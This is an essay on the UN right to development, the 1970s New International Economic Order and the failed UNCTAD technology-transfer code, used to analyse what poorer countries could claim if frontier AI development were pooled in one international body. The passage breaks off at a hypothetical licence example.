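# The Right to Development, the New International Economic Order and Claims to AI

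## What it means to claim a right to a technology

The United Nations (UN) General Assembly declared the right to development a human right in 1986. The declaration came out of a longer campaign by developing countries to change the terms on which they traded, borrowed and acquired technology, a campaign best known for the New International Economic Order of 1974. Many governments now make similar demands about artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals for keeping the most powerful AI systems safe would have one international body build all of them and forbid anyone else to do so. Could a country with no such systems of its own object that this arrangement infringed its right to development?

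A country that claims a right to a technology may be asking to use it, to build it or to take part in decisions about it. The meaning of the claim depends on which of these the country wants, on how far the right legally binds anyone, and on whether the right belongs to the government, to the people as a whole or to each citizen.

### The UN bodies

According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, all 193 UN member states sit in the Assembly with one vote each, and the Assembly makes recommendations to states. Important questions, such as the UN budget or peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, and other questions need a simple majority. However, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote.

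Developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven of them founded it on 15 June 1964, and it has kept the name while growing to 134 members, more than two thirds of the General Assembly. If all its members vote together, the group can pass a resolution that every rich country opposes.

The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) dates from the same meeting. According to UNCTAD's *History*, developing countries had called for a conference on their place in world trade, and the 1964 meeting in Geneva grew into a permanent organisation under the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch. It became the main forum for bargaining between rich and poor countries over trade and technology. Its members also tried and failed to write a code of conduct on technology transfer. UNCTAD (1995) reports that its 1992 conference found no conditions for full agreement on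 the code.

### Treaties, resolutions and custom

A treaty binds the states that join it. If a treaty created an international AI body and promised each member a share of the revenue, the members could hold the body to that promise. But a treaty that banned private or national AI projects would not by itself bind a country that refused to join.

A General Assembly resolution is, for most purposes, a recommendation, and a government that votes for one takes on no legal duty. The 1974 texts on the New International Economic Order and the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development are all resolutions, which is why so much of the later argument is about how a resolution might become law.

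That route relies on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires a general practice among states that they accept as law (*opinio juris*). The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. States accept a practice as law when they follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Rich countries give foreign aid every year, for example, but if they do so as a matter of policy or generosity, the practice creates no duty to continue.

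A vote in the Assembly can be evidence of what states accept as law, but it cannot establish a customary rule by itself. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN expert body that drafted the conclusions on customary law, rules out "instant custom" in its commentary and requires proof that states behave as the resolution prescribes, however large the majority. The Commission also advises caution about the votes, because governments often cast them for political reasons. Votes against, abstentions and governments' explanations of their votes can all be evidence that a rule lacks acceptance.

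A further difficulty arises when the states in the minority are the ones that would have to perform the duty. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, which the Commission quotes, the judges asked whether a treaty rule had become custom. They looked for practice that included the states "whose interests are specially affected". States that have technology to share would surely be among those specially affected by a rule about handing it over.

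Some resolutions do pass the test. In its advisory opinion *Separation of the Chagos* (2019), the International Court of Justice held that resolution 1514 of 1960, on the independence of colonies, declared a rule of custom, the right of peoples to self-determination. The opinion concerned islands that Britain detached from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. Eighty-nine states had voted for the resolution and nine had abstained, but no state taking part had contested the right itself. Some abstainers had said only that putting it into effect would take time. Decolonisation followed, and states repeated the principle in two human rights treaties in 1966 and in a consensus declaration in 1970.

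The Court had reached the opposite result on nuclear weapons in 1996. The Assembly had passed several resolutions calling their use illegal, but many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges found that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish that states accepted a legal ban.

The law professor Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, records that the 1986 Declaration passed with 146 votes in favour, one against (the United States) and eight abstentions. Nine states withheld their support, exactly as many as in 1960, so the vote count cannot explain why the 1960 text became customary law while the 1986 text has no such settled standing. The substance of the objections matters more. The United States later put on record, in connection with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, that it opposed the idea of development as a right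 at all. Subedi credits the 1986 text with wide influence on later instruments, but says that it is not legally binding and has yet to be turned into concrete obligations.

Even if a right to technology became customary international law, a state could be exempt under the persistent objector rule if it had objected clearly and openly while the custom was forming and had kept objecting since. The International Law Commission describes these requirements as stringent, but a duty to share technology would achieve little if the technology's main owners were exempt. The Commission adds that opposition from a significant number of states can prevent a rule from forming at all.

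### Technology transfer

Technology transfer means passing on the knowledge, rights, equipment and skills that people need to make or run something. It can happen by sale, licence, aid or legal obligation, and the term covers deals that vary widely in value.

Suppose a factory in Ghana wants to make a water pump patented by a German company. A bare patent licence protects the factory from a lawsuit, but the factory may still never produce a pump that works. The patent is a public document, and the factory's engineers will not find in it which alloy cracks in the heat, how to set the machines, or what the German engineers learned from several years of faulty pumps. A fuller licence would add that know-how, staff training, and spare parts until the factory could make its own. A diplomat could report either licence as technology transfer.

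Licences that cover more than patents are common. UNDP and WHO, the UN's development and health agencies, note in a briefing on medicines and vaccines that technology licences also cover trade secrets and often deal with technical assistance. UNCTAD's *Transfer of Technology Instruments* likewise includes the know-how of production processes in technological knowledge, and considers the ability to adapt a technology as well as the ability to acquire it.

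The draft code that states negotiated at UNCTAD defined technology transfer more strictly than everyday usage does. It covered the transfer of "systematic knowledge" for making a product, applying a process or rendering a service, and excluded the mere sale or lease of goods. By that standard, a shipment of finished pumps counts only as trade. A subscription to an AI model looks much the same, because the customer gets answers from the system but learns nothing about how to build one.

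### Frontier AI and pooling

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Newer systems soon surpass older ones, so a country that obtains this year's best system will not stay at the frontier unless it also has some claim to the next one.

Few organisations can do this work, because it takes very large numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of data, engineers with scarce experience, and training methods that companies guard closely. The money and the people are concentrated in a handful of firms. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists the United States and China as the main countries hosting such firms in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Chips are a separate bottleneck, with a supply chain that runs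 through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States, which has worked with those suppliers to restrict what China can buy.

More countries can use the systems than can build them. In the same month, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, though not in some areas of Ukraine. People in many countries that could not have built such a system already had it on their phones.

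Pooling means placing all frontier AI development in one international body and forbidding it elsewhere. A joint laboratory that works alongside private companies, as CERN works alongside other physics laboratories, is cooperation but not pooling, because the companies can keep developing frontier AI. Plans for pooling differ considerably in what they offer countries outside the leading group.

### Four kinds of claim

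When a government says that it has a right to a technology, it may be making any of four demands.

A claim to access is a demand to use the technology or to share in its proceeds. Under pooling, the international body would owe access to governments, or directly to the people who want to use its systems. It could offer affordable applications, a connection that lets local software use the model, or a payment out of revenue. Dennis and colleagues also list openly released models, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. They worry that the provider can go back on such arrangements, which might leave a country that had planned around the promised benefits more exposed than if it had never received any.

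A claim to capacity is a claim to the computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of model training needed to build the technology oneself. It is difficult to settle who owes what under such a claim because private companies own the know-how in most industries, including AI. A government that promises this know-how to another country can deliver only what it can buy from its firms or compel them to hand over. A pooled body would hold the knowledge itself, so it could not give this reason for refusing to share it, but it might well have others, above all security.

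Freedom to develop is a demand that nobody forbid the claimant to build. All other states owe this duty, as would the international body, and they satisfy it by not interfering. This costs them no money, but it also gives a poor country no chips. Export controls are a borderline case. A government that refuses to sell chips does not forbid anyone to build, but if it persuades the few other suppliers to refuse as well, the effect on the buyer may be close to that of a ban.

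The last of the four is a claim to take part in decisions about the technology. The body and its member governments would owe the states outside the leading group seats, votes or at least consultation, though how much influence a seat gives depends on the voting rules. Dennis and colleagues argue for including low- and middle-income countries in AI governance generally, not only in talks about sharing benefits.

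A country can easily have one of these demands met without the others. A pooled body might give Kenya free use of its best model and a yearly payment, while its founding treaty forbids Kenya to train a comparable model. This would fully satisfy Kenya's claim to access but take away its freedom to develop such a model itself. If the body also hired Kenyan engineers, it would go some way towards meeting the demand for capacity, though the engineers could use their most advanced skills only while working there. None of these terms determines whether Kenya would have a vote on the governing council. Today Kenya is in nearly the reverse position, because no international rule stops it from building frontier AI but it lacks the means.

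Dennis and colleagues describe a milder version of the same trade, in which a provider shares its AI on condition that the recipient does not develop competing models. They cite a precedent from climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many technology projects had intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

Political slogans tend to combine these claims. Dennis and colleagues define "technological self-determination" as "a nation's capacity to independently develop, adopt, and regulate technologies" in line with its own values and without undue outside control. This definition covers the capacity and freedom to develop technology, and the power to regulate is close to a say in how technology is governed. Cheap AI subscriptions would therefore leave most of a government's request for self-determination unmet.

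### States, peoples and persons

It also matters who is claiming the right. A state's right belongs to the state as a legal body, and its government exercises it. If a treaty gives Kenya a seat on a council, the Kenyan government chooses who sits there and may agree to trade the seat for something else.

A people's right is a collective right, which belongs to the group and not only to its individual members. A government cannot always sign it away. In the Chagos case, Mauritian ministers had agreed in principle to the detachment of the islands in 1965, while Britain still ruled Mauritius. The International Court of Justice held that this agreement did not express the free and genuine will of the people. It also held that every state has a legal interest in protecting self-determination, so the injured people are not the only ones who can complain of a violation. The court's reasoning relied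 heavily on the ministers' lack of real power under colonial rule, and it would be hard to extend to an independent government that knowingly signs an AI treaty.

A people can also be just part of a state's population. First Nations in Canada and Māori in New Zealand, for example, have their own principles and networks for controlling data about their communities. Such a group's dispute may be with its own government. In 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights recognised the right to development in a case that the Endorois community brought against Kenya.

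A person's right to development is mainly a claim against their own state. The 1986 Declaration gives the right to "every human person and all peoples." According to Subedi, individuals are its central holders and states have most of the duties. The Declaration does not expressly list states as holders, but he thinks it can be read to include them because it also gives them a right to make their own development policies. On that reading, a state could bring a claim against other states, and possibly against the international community.

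Whether states or individuals hold the right affects what a pooled body must provide to satisfy it. Money sent to a national treasury may satisfy a state but never reach its citizens. A free service on every phone could help individuals a great deal while leaving their government with no capacity and no vote. Freedom to develop is the hardest of the four to frame as a personal right, because governments already license or forbid many kinds of dangerous work. A government that objects to pooling on this ground is usually defending its own power to decide what its citizens and companies may build.

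## Technology in the New International Economic Order, 1962 to 1977

### From independence to economic demands

In the 1950s and 1960s, newly independent governments were mainly concerned with controlling oil, copper and land. Foreign companies often held mines and oilfields under long contracts, many of which outlasted colonial rule. But independence gave the new states votes at the UN, which grew from 51 members in 1945 to 138 by the end of 1974. The law lecturer Forji Amin (2026), in *Revisiting the Charter on Economic Rights and Duties of States*, describes how their arrival made the General Assembly far more assertive and let poorer countries press their economic grievances together.

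On 14 December 1962 the Assembly adopted resolution 1803, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. Under the resolution, peoples and nations have a right to control their natural wealth and must exercise it for national development and the well-being of their people. Brower and Tepe (1975), in *The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, quote the conditions on this right. A government that nationalised foreign property had to pay "appropriate compensation" under both international law and its own, and it had to honour investment agreements in good faith. The resolution therefore protected Western investors while recognising developing countries' control over their resources.

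A country that controlled its mines still could not set the price of its ore. Prebisch, UNCTAD's first leader, had argued since 1950 that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods traded on structurally unequal terms. If copper prices keep falling relative to machine prices, a copper exporter has to ship more copper each year to buy the same machine. One remedy was to manufacture at home, but building factories required foreign designs, equipment and expertise.

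Dependency theorists, many of them Latin American economists and sociologists, doubted that buying this technology would make a country independent. The Brazilian economist Theotônio dos Santos argued in *The Structure of Dependence* (1970) that large foreign companies held the patents on modern machinery and either charged royalties for its use or brought it in as their own investment and kept control, rather than selling it like an ordinary good.

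Suppose Peru wants to make refrigerators. A local factory licenses a design from an American company, buys the machines and compressors from the same company, and pays in dollars that Peru earns by exporting copper. Peru no longer imports refrigerators, but it now imports parts and pays royalties every year. Peruvian engineers learn to run the production line, but the American company designs the next model in the United States, so Peru has to buy again when that model comes out. The machines also suit a country where labour is expensive, so the factory creates few jobs.

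On this account, access to technology can deepen dependence if it comes without capacity. The theory was too pessimistic about some countries. South Korea and Taiwan bought much foreign technology and later became leading producers of their own, though their governments intervened heavily to ensure local firms learned from what they bought.

Technology became a subject of open bargaining at UNCTAD's third conference, in Santiago in April and May 1972. According to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*, the 96 developing countries there disagreed among themselves. Some wanted more trade and aid, while others blamed imperialism for the gap between rich and poor. Britain called a proposed technology bank nonsense. The United States refused to give its companies incentives to transfer technology faster or to employ local workers and experts. The resulting resolution was modest. It encouraged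 developing countries to register technology contracts and help local firms negotiate them, and asked rich countries to help identify business practices that restricted technology transfer.

At the same conference, President Luis Echeverría of Mexico proposed a charter of states' economic rights and duties. His list of principles, which Brower and Tepe reproduce, included technology transfer alongside control of natural resources, limits on foreign companies and stable prices for basic products. UNCTAD voted 90 to 0 to set up a working group to draft the charter. Nineteen states abstained, including the United States.

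Before the oil crisis, developing countries had few ways to make rich countries listen. In October 1973 Arab producers cut off oil to countries they regarded as supporters of Israel, and within a few months OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had roughly quadrupled the price. President Houari Boumediène of Algeria then called for a special session of the General Assembly on raw materials and development, which opened on 9 April 1974. The price rise seriously harmed many poor countries that imported oil, and much of the session dealt with emergency help for them, but the Group of 77 stayed together.

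### What the texts asked for

The UN General Assembly's special session produced two documents, the *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) and a longer Programme of Action. The Assembly adopted the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* that December. Most of the technology provisions in the three documents are claims to access, to capacity, or to both.

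| Provision | What the Assembly called for | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, paragraph 4(p) | Access to modern science and technology, technology transfer, and the creation of indigenous technology | Access and capacity |
| Programme, section IV(a) | An international code of conduct for technology transfer | Mainly access, on regulated terms |
| Programme, section IV(b) | Access on improved terms, and adaptation of technology to local conditions | Access, with some capacity |
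| Programme, section IV(c) | Much more help with research and with indigenous technology | Capacity |
| Programme, section IV(d) | Commercial practices that suit developing countries, and an end to abuse of sellers' rights | Access |
| Programme, section IV(e) | Joint research on natural resources and energy | Capacity |
| Charter, Article 13(1) | A right of every state to benefit from advances in science and technology | Access |
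| Charter, Article 13(2) | Technology transfer, access for developing countries, and indigenous technology | Access and capacity |
| Charter, Article 13(3) | Help from developed countries in building up scientific and technological infrastructure | Capacity |
| Charter, Article 13(4) | Joint work on guidelines or regulations for technology transfer | Mainly access, with a say in the rules |

All three documents use the term "indigenous technology", which means technology that developing countries create for themselves, in forms that suit their economies. A government could not meet this request by selling finished products, however cheaply. The drafters had evidently accepted the argument about dependence, since they nearly always mentioned creating technology alongside access to it. The code in section IV(a) is the one that UNCTAD's members failed to agree on.

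The wording is much weaker on who must do what. Paragraph 4(p) lists "giving" access and "promoting" transfer among the principles of the new order without saying who must do either. Section IV of the Programme opens with "All efforts should be made". Article 13 of the Charter begins more firmly, saying that every state "has the right to benefit" from science and technology, but the paragraphs that follow say only what other states "should" do. The next article, on trade, uses stronger wording, saying that every state "has the duty" to cooperate.

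Article 13 also protects the owners of technology. States should promote transfer "with proper regard for all legitimate interests", including the rights and duties of holders, suppliers and recipients. If Nigeria had asked a Swiss company for a secret process for making a drug, Nigeria could have cited this paragraph's provision on facilitating access and the company its provision on holders' rights, and the Charter has no rule for deciding between them.

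None of the technology provisions grants a freedom to develop. The nearest equivalents are in the general articles on sovereignty. Under Article 2 of the Charter, each state has full permanent sovereignty over its wealth, natural resources and "economic activities". Under Article 7, each state may choose its own means and goals of development, and other states must help remove obstacles to the use of its resources. A government could argue that building AI systems is an economic activity and a means of development. But the negotiators were thinking of foreign oil companies and mines, and the Charter does not address technologies that might be too dangerous for some states to build.

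### Participation, groupings and coercion

Under Article 10 of the Charter, all states are legally equal and have the right to take part "fully and effectively" in international decisions on economic, financial and monetary problems, and to share equitably in the benefits. They must take part through the appropriate organisations, under those organisations' "existing and evolving rules". This last condition makes the article much weaker, because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives rich members more votes than poor ones, and a rich member could argue that poor countries were already taking part under the existing rules.

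Under Article 12, when states transfer some of their powers to a grouping, the Charter applies to the grouping in those matters, and its members must cooperate to ensure that it complies. The grouping must also have full regard for the legitimate interests of outsiders, especially developing countries. The obvious example was the European Economic Community (EEC), which already set its members' trade policy. Brower and Tepe report that the sponsors reworded the article, apparently at the request of EEC members, so that it would apply in a way consistent with states' responsibilities as members of a grouping. The principle could matter for an international AI body, because states could not escape the Charter's commitments by handing their powers to a joint institution. However, the article refers to "subregional, regional and interregional" cooperation, so it is unclear whether it would cover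 a worldwide organisation.

Article 32 bars states from using economic or political measures to coerce another state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights". An earlier draft also banned coercion to secure "advantages of any kind", which might have covered much ordinary hard bargaining. The sponsors removed that phrase after Western states objected to it. The negotiators never settled what counted as coercion. Some asked whether it included withholding goods from trade, refusing a loan or withdrawing a tariff concession. The answer would have affected the Arab oil boycott as well as American sanctions, and the same question would remain open today for a government facing export controls on AI chips.

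### How the Assembly adopted them

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration and the Programme of Action without a vote on 1 May 1974. According to the record of its *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974), delegates waited three hours for the documents and then approved both within minutes. They spent the evening explaining which parts they did not accept.

The American ambassador, John Scali, refused to call the result a consensus. He said the United States had stayed silent only because a last-minute objection would have made the divisions worse. "The steamroller is not the vehicle for solving vital, complex problems," he told the Assembly. He objected mainly that the Declaration recognised a right to nationalise but omitted the duty, included in resolution 1803, to pay compensation under international law. He also rejected producers' cartels and any fixed link between the prices of poor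 countries' exports and imports.

West Germany, Canada, Australia, France and Belgium shared at least some of these reservations. Canada would have abstained on the Programme if there had been a separate vote on it. South Africa, then under apartheid, dissociated itself from both documents. China supported them but disliked the word "interdependence", which it thought the superpowers might use to claim a veto over poorer countries' decisions.

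Technology drew few objections by comparison. France would have preferred "directives" to a "code of conduct", and Belgium, speaking also for Luxembourg, wanted the technology section to fit in with work already under way at UNCTAD. No speaker that evening objected specifically to paragraph 4(p). The lack of objection is weak evidence of legal agreement, because governments were accepting or rejecting a package and the paragraph committed none of them to anything definite.

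The Charter was harder to agree on. The chair of the working group, Jorge Castañeda of Mexico, wanted it to state binding legal rights and duties. He argued that merely codifying existing law would defend a system that had failed two-thirds of humanity. The United States doubted that states would accept such sweeping obligations. Before the vote, the sponsors removed a description of the Charter as a "first step in the codification" of the subject, along with a phrase about codifying and developing rules. Brower and Tepe read these changes as a sign that even the sponsors no longer insisted on a binding text. Both were American lawyers critical of the Charter, and Brower had been acting legal adviser at the State Department, but the changes to the draft support their reading on this point.

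Nine European countries asked for more time to negotiate, and the Assembly's economic committee refused by 81 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions. The committee then voted on most of the articles one by one. Its report on the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* (1974) gives these results:

| Article | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(2)(c) | Nationalisation and compensation | 104 | 16 | 6 |
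| 10 | Participation in decisions | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Groupings of states | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | Science and technology | 129 | 0 | 0 |

No state voted against Article 32 on coercion, though 11 abstained. The main dispute was over Article 2, under which a state that nationalised foreign property "should" pay appropriate compensation, taking into account its own laws and any circumstances it considered relevant. Its own courts would settle disputes unless the states concerned agreed otherwise. Fourteen industrialised countries proposed a substitute requiring just compensation and respect for international obligations, but the majority voted it down. None of these 14 countries' many other amendments concerned Article 13.

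On 12 December 1974 the full Assembly adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany voted against. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. Forji Amin points out that every opponent and abstainer came from the global North, but several Northern countries supported the Charter. Australia, Finland, New Zealand and Sweden had voted for it in committee six days earlier, as had the Soviet Union and its allies.

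The opponents nevertheless owned much of the technology that developing countries wanted. According to Brower and Tepe, developing countries could not get such favourable terms in treaty negotiations, so they used the Charter to create an impression of general support and put pressure on future lawmaking. Castañeda would probably have described the aim more sympathetically, but he wanted new rules that went beyond existing law.

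### Texaco v. Libya

An oil dispute soon tested whether the resolutions of 1974 had changed the law. Between 1955 and 1968 Libya had granted fourteen concessions to two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic Oil. The concessions were to last at least fifty years, and Libya had promised not to alter the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Libya nationalised 51 per cent of the companies' interests in 1973 and the rest in 1974. The companies went to arbitration, Libya refused to take part, and the President of the International Court of Justice appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, to decide the case alone.

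Dupuy issued his award on 19 January 1977. According to the excerpts in TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), he accepted that customary international law gives every state the right to nationalise. But he held that a state also exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, so it cannot later invoke sovereignty to break that promise. He found Libya in breach and ordered it to perform the contracts.

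The remaining argument was that the newer UN resolutions had freed Libya from the older rules. Dupuy answered it by looking at who had supported each resolution. Many developing countries had voted for Resolution 1803, as had Western market economies, including the United States. Because its support came from different regions and economic systems, he took it to reflect customary law. Western states had attached reservations to the 1974 Declaration, and the main capital-exporting countries had opposed the Charter's article on compensation or declined to support it. Dupuy treated that article as a political statement about what the law should become, and said that only non-industrialised states had backed it. That claim was overstated if he meant the whole Charter, since Sweden and Australia had voted for it. His main point was sounder, because the states whose investors stood to lose had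 not accepted the new rule.

In April 1977 another arbitrator, Sobhi Mahmassani, reached a different conclusion from Dupuy's in a parallel claim by another American oil company. According to ICCA's *Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO) v Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), he did not find the nationalisation wrongful. He did hold that the company was entitled to compensation. Libya never carried out Dupuy's order to restore the concessions. In September 1977 it settled with the two companies in Dupuy's case by agreeing to supply them with $152 million worth of crude oil.

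Dupuy's method gives a more favourable result for Article 13, on technology, than for the article on compensation, because rich and poor countries both voted for Article 13 and nobody opposed it in the committee. However, the article mainly sets out what states "should" do, with proper regard for the owners of technology. A court that accepted every word of it as law would still struggle to order a country to hand over a particular process. The vote also could not supply the state practice that a customary rule needs.

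### What the programme was for, and whom it served

Historians disagree about what the developing countries were trying to achieve. The political theorist Adom Getachew, in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), presents the New International Economic Order as an attempt to complete decolonisation. She argues that stronger states and foreign companies could still dominate a formally independent country, so real self-determination required different international rules. She describes the goal as a "welfare world", in which redistribution between countries would serve some of the purposes that the welfare state serves within them.

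The historian Samuel Moyn puts more weight on equality. In *Not Enough* (2018) he contrasts the programme with the human rights movement that grew in the same decade. The programme's supporters wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor states, while human rights campaigners mostly tried to secure a basic minimum for individuals. Vaccines and telephones for everyone might provide that minimum, but a poor country would need its own laboratories and factories to become equal to a rich one.

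Gilman, in *The NIEO as Usable Past*, focuses more on what became of the programme's ideas. The programme had stalled by the early 1980s, and the World Bank and the IMF were soon lending to poor countries on condition that they cut subsidies, privatised companies and opened their markets. The programme had blamed poverty on the international system, but the lenders' new doctrine blamed national policies. Gilman sees the older demands return in climate negotiations, where the Group of 77 has asked for technology and aid, arguing that rich countries caused most of the damage. But he warns against nostalgia, because some of the obstacles that defeated the programme in the 1970s may remain.

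These readings are partly compatible, but they suggest different tests of success. On Getachew's reading, a country that received ample foreign technology but remained exposed to the supplier's decisions would have gained little. Moyn's comparison focuses on how far behind the country remained.

Critics often object that the programme gave power to governments rather than to their people. Gilman notes that its supporters treated the state, rather than the individual, as the moral unit of account. The Charter does this in Article 13, which gives the right to benefit from science to "every State". Chile under Augusto Pinochet, Uganda under Idi Amin and Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko all voted for the Charter in committee. Money or technology transferred to such governments could easily have strengthened their police or enriched their leaders.

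The Charter's opening principles included respect for human rights, and Article 7 made each state responsible for ensuring that its people took full part in the process and benefits of development. But the Charter gave citizens nowhere to complain if their government ignored this responsibility. The only regular check was a review at every fifth session of the General Assembly, in which governments would discuss one another's progress.

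Getachew's account supports a better reply. Citizens cannot govern themselves if a foreign company or a stronger state can punish them for the government they choose, so democracy requires some protection for states. The system that replaced the programme also did not clearly return power to the people, since foreign lenders set many of the terms of economic policy.

This reply holds only partly for Chile. When Salvador Allende, its elected president, addressed the Santiago conference in 1972, his government had nationalised the copper mines and the United States was already restricting credit to put pressure on him. A rule against economic coercion might have helped Chilean voters then. But Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973, and by the time Chile voted for the Charter, the same rule would have protected a dictatorship from foreign sanctions.

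## The failed UNCTAD code on technology transfer, 1974 to 1995

### Restrictive licences and the first national laws

When the General Assembly called for a code of conduct in 1974, several Latin American governments already regulated the contracts through which their companies bought foreign technology. These contracts often limited what the buyer could do. A licence to make dyes in Bogotá might oblige the factory to buy its chemicals from the licensor, to sell only in Colombia and to hand over any improvements its engineers made. Lawyers call such terms restrictive practices. Licensors defended them as protection for their secrets, brands and other markets, but a small company with one possible supplier could hardly refuse them.

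In December 1970 the Andean Group (Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) adopted Decision 24, a set of common rules. As UNCTAD's *Transfer of Technology* (2001) explains, a government office had to examine every technology contract, estimate its benefits and approve or reject it. The office could not approve a contract that tied the buyer to the seller's supplies, fixed resale prices, limited production, banned exports or rival technologies, or charged royalties on unused patents. Japan and South Korea had taken a similar approach earlier, and Mexico and Brazil issued their own regulations.

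A company that disliked Peru's rules could still take its technology to a country with looser ones. If every country applied the same standards, it would lose that option.

### From the Pugwash draft to the conference

In 1974, the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists best known for its work on nuclear weapons, produced the first draft of an international code on technology transfer. Geoffrey Oldham, a science policy researcher whom the STEPS Centre interviewed in 2009, recalled that developing countries wanted a mandatory code, while Western countries wanted a voluntary one or none at all. Pugwash hoped its draft would break the deadlock, but the Western governments rejected it. The news service SUNS (1990) nevertheless described the draft as a basic input into the later negotiations.

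States negotiated at UNCTAD in blocs. Group B consisted of the Western industrial countries and Japan, and Group D of the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies. China negotiated separately.

In 1975 Mexico presented a draft for the Group of 77, and Group B presented its own. *Transfer of Technology and Developing Nations* (Blakeney 1987) compares them. The Group of 77 wanted a binding code with a long list of prohibited practices. The code would have applied to every technology contract, including those between a parent company and its subsidiary, and would have required sellers to give guarantees. Group B proposed a non-binding code with a much shorter list, on the principle that the obligations in a contract should be acceptable to both sides. The Soviet Union, on behalf of Group D, endorsed much of the Group of 77's draft but wanted to exempt transactions between governments.

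That exemption would have suited Group D. *East–South Relations at UNCTAD* (Cutler 1983) reports that Group D members transferred technology to developing countries through agreements between governments or joint ventures. Strict rules for Western companies and their subsidiaries would not have hurt Group D members, and might have helped them as buyers of Western technology.

The negotiating conference opened in October 1978 and had held six sessions by June 1985. According to the experts' report in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988), the main progress came between 1976 and 1980, and the talks then slowed considerably.

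### The draft of June 1985

UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) records what the negotiators had achieved by the end of the sixth session. They put disputed words in square brackets, used asterisks to show which group wanted them, and moved longer disagreements to appendices.

| Part of the draft | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | All peoples have the right to benefit from advances in science and technology | The code's legal status |
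| 1. Definitions and scope | What counts as technology transfer, and who counts as a party | Whether to cover a deal within one country if a foreign company controls one of the parties |
| 2. Objectives and principles | Balanced bargains, wider access on mutually agreed terms, respect for sovereignty and patents | Whether parties "shall" or "should" refrain from restrictive practices |
| 3. National regulation | States may screen contracts and control payments, but should apply published rules fairly | Nothing |
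| 4. Restrictive practices | Most of the wording on 14 practices | The title, the introductory paragraphs, key qualifying words and six further practices |
| 5. Responsibilities of the parties | Good faith, fair prices, and disclosure of known safety risks | Confidentiality, and a clause on disputes |
| 6. Special treatment for developing countries | Help with information, research, laboratories and training | Nothing |
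| 7. International collaboration | Exchange of information, joint programmes, agreements on double taxation | Whether to call restrictive practices "business" practices |
| 8. Institutions | A forum for discussion and studies, with no power to judge governments or companies | Which UNCTAD committee would run it, and what a later review could decide |
| 9. Applicable law and disputes | Nothing | The whole chapter |

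The amount of agreement is a little misleading. Stanisław Sołtysiński, a Polish lawyer who wrote one of the papers UNCTAD published in 1988, pointed out that countries rarely had mandatory laws on the matters covered by the agreed chapters, but did have them on the matters covered by Chapters 4 and 9. He suspected that each bloc had tacitly assumed it would not have to change its own laws.

### Binding rules or guidelines

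The Group of 77 said in its preamble that only a legally binding instrument could regulate technology transfer effectively, while Group B proposed "guidelines" in its version. The developing countries had in practice conceded this point well before 1985, when they agreed to negotiate a voluntary code that the General Assembly would adopt by resolution and to leave the code's legal status to a review conference about five years later. The president of the negotiating conference, a Czechoslovak diplomat named Pravda, proposed calling the code a set of "universally acceptable recommendations".

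Sołtysiński thought that postponing the question had made the other disputes harder to settle, because nobody could tell what a concession was worth. If the Group of 77 agreed that a parent company could impose restrictions on its subsidiary, for example, it was unclear whether Brazil would have to repeal a law that prohibited such restrictions. The Group of 77 also wanted a clause under which the code could not justify conduct that broke national law. With that clause, Brazil could keep its law or even pass a stricter one, and the Western countries would have gained very little from the concession.

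### Whose law and whose courts

The Group of 77 originally wanted the recipient country's law to govern the contract and that country's courts to settle disputes. Group B wanted companies to be free to choose the governing law and to go to arbitration.

The choice of law could decide whether a national technology law had any effect. If Ghana prohibited export bans in licences, a German licensor could still write one into the contract, choose German law and take disputes to arbitrators in Europe. Under Pravda's compromise, the parties could choose their law, but their choice would not displace national rules that no contract can override, so a Ghanaian prohibition of that kind would still have applied. The Group of 77's last proposal was stricter and allowed a choice of law only if the receiving country's law permitted it.

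Luiz Olavo Baptista, a Brazilian lawyer who also wrote for UNCTAD, saw a double standard in the Western position. Group B countries would never give up the power to block a technology sale on national security grounds, whatever the contract said. He asked why development could not override a contract if security could. Pravda's wording would probably have allowed both, since export controls are also rules that companies cannot contract out of. The experts who met in 1987 thought Pravda's text adequate, so this dispute was probably close to a solution.

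### One licence under four texts

Chapter 4 was harder to settle. Suppose the Ghanaian factory that wants to make German water pumps receives a licence with three conditions. The factory must buy all its motors from the German company, although an Indian supplier could make equivalent motors from an open specification. It may not export pumps, and it must give the German company exclusive rights to any improvements, without payment. The German company holds a patent in Nigeria and has granted an exclusive licence in Côte d'Ivoire, but has neither in Togo.

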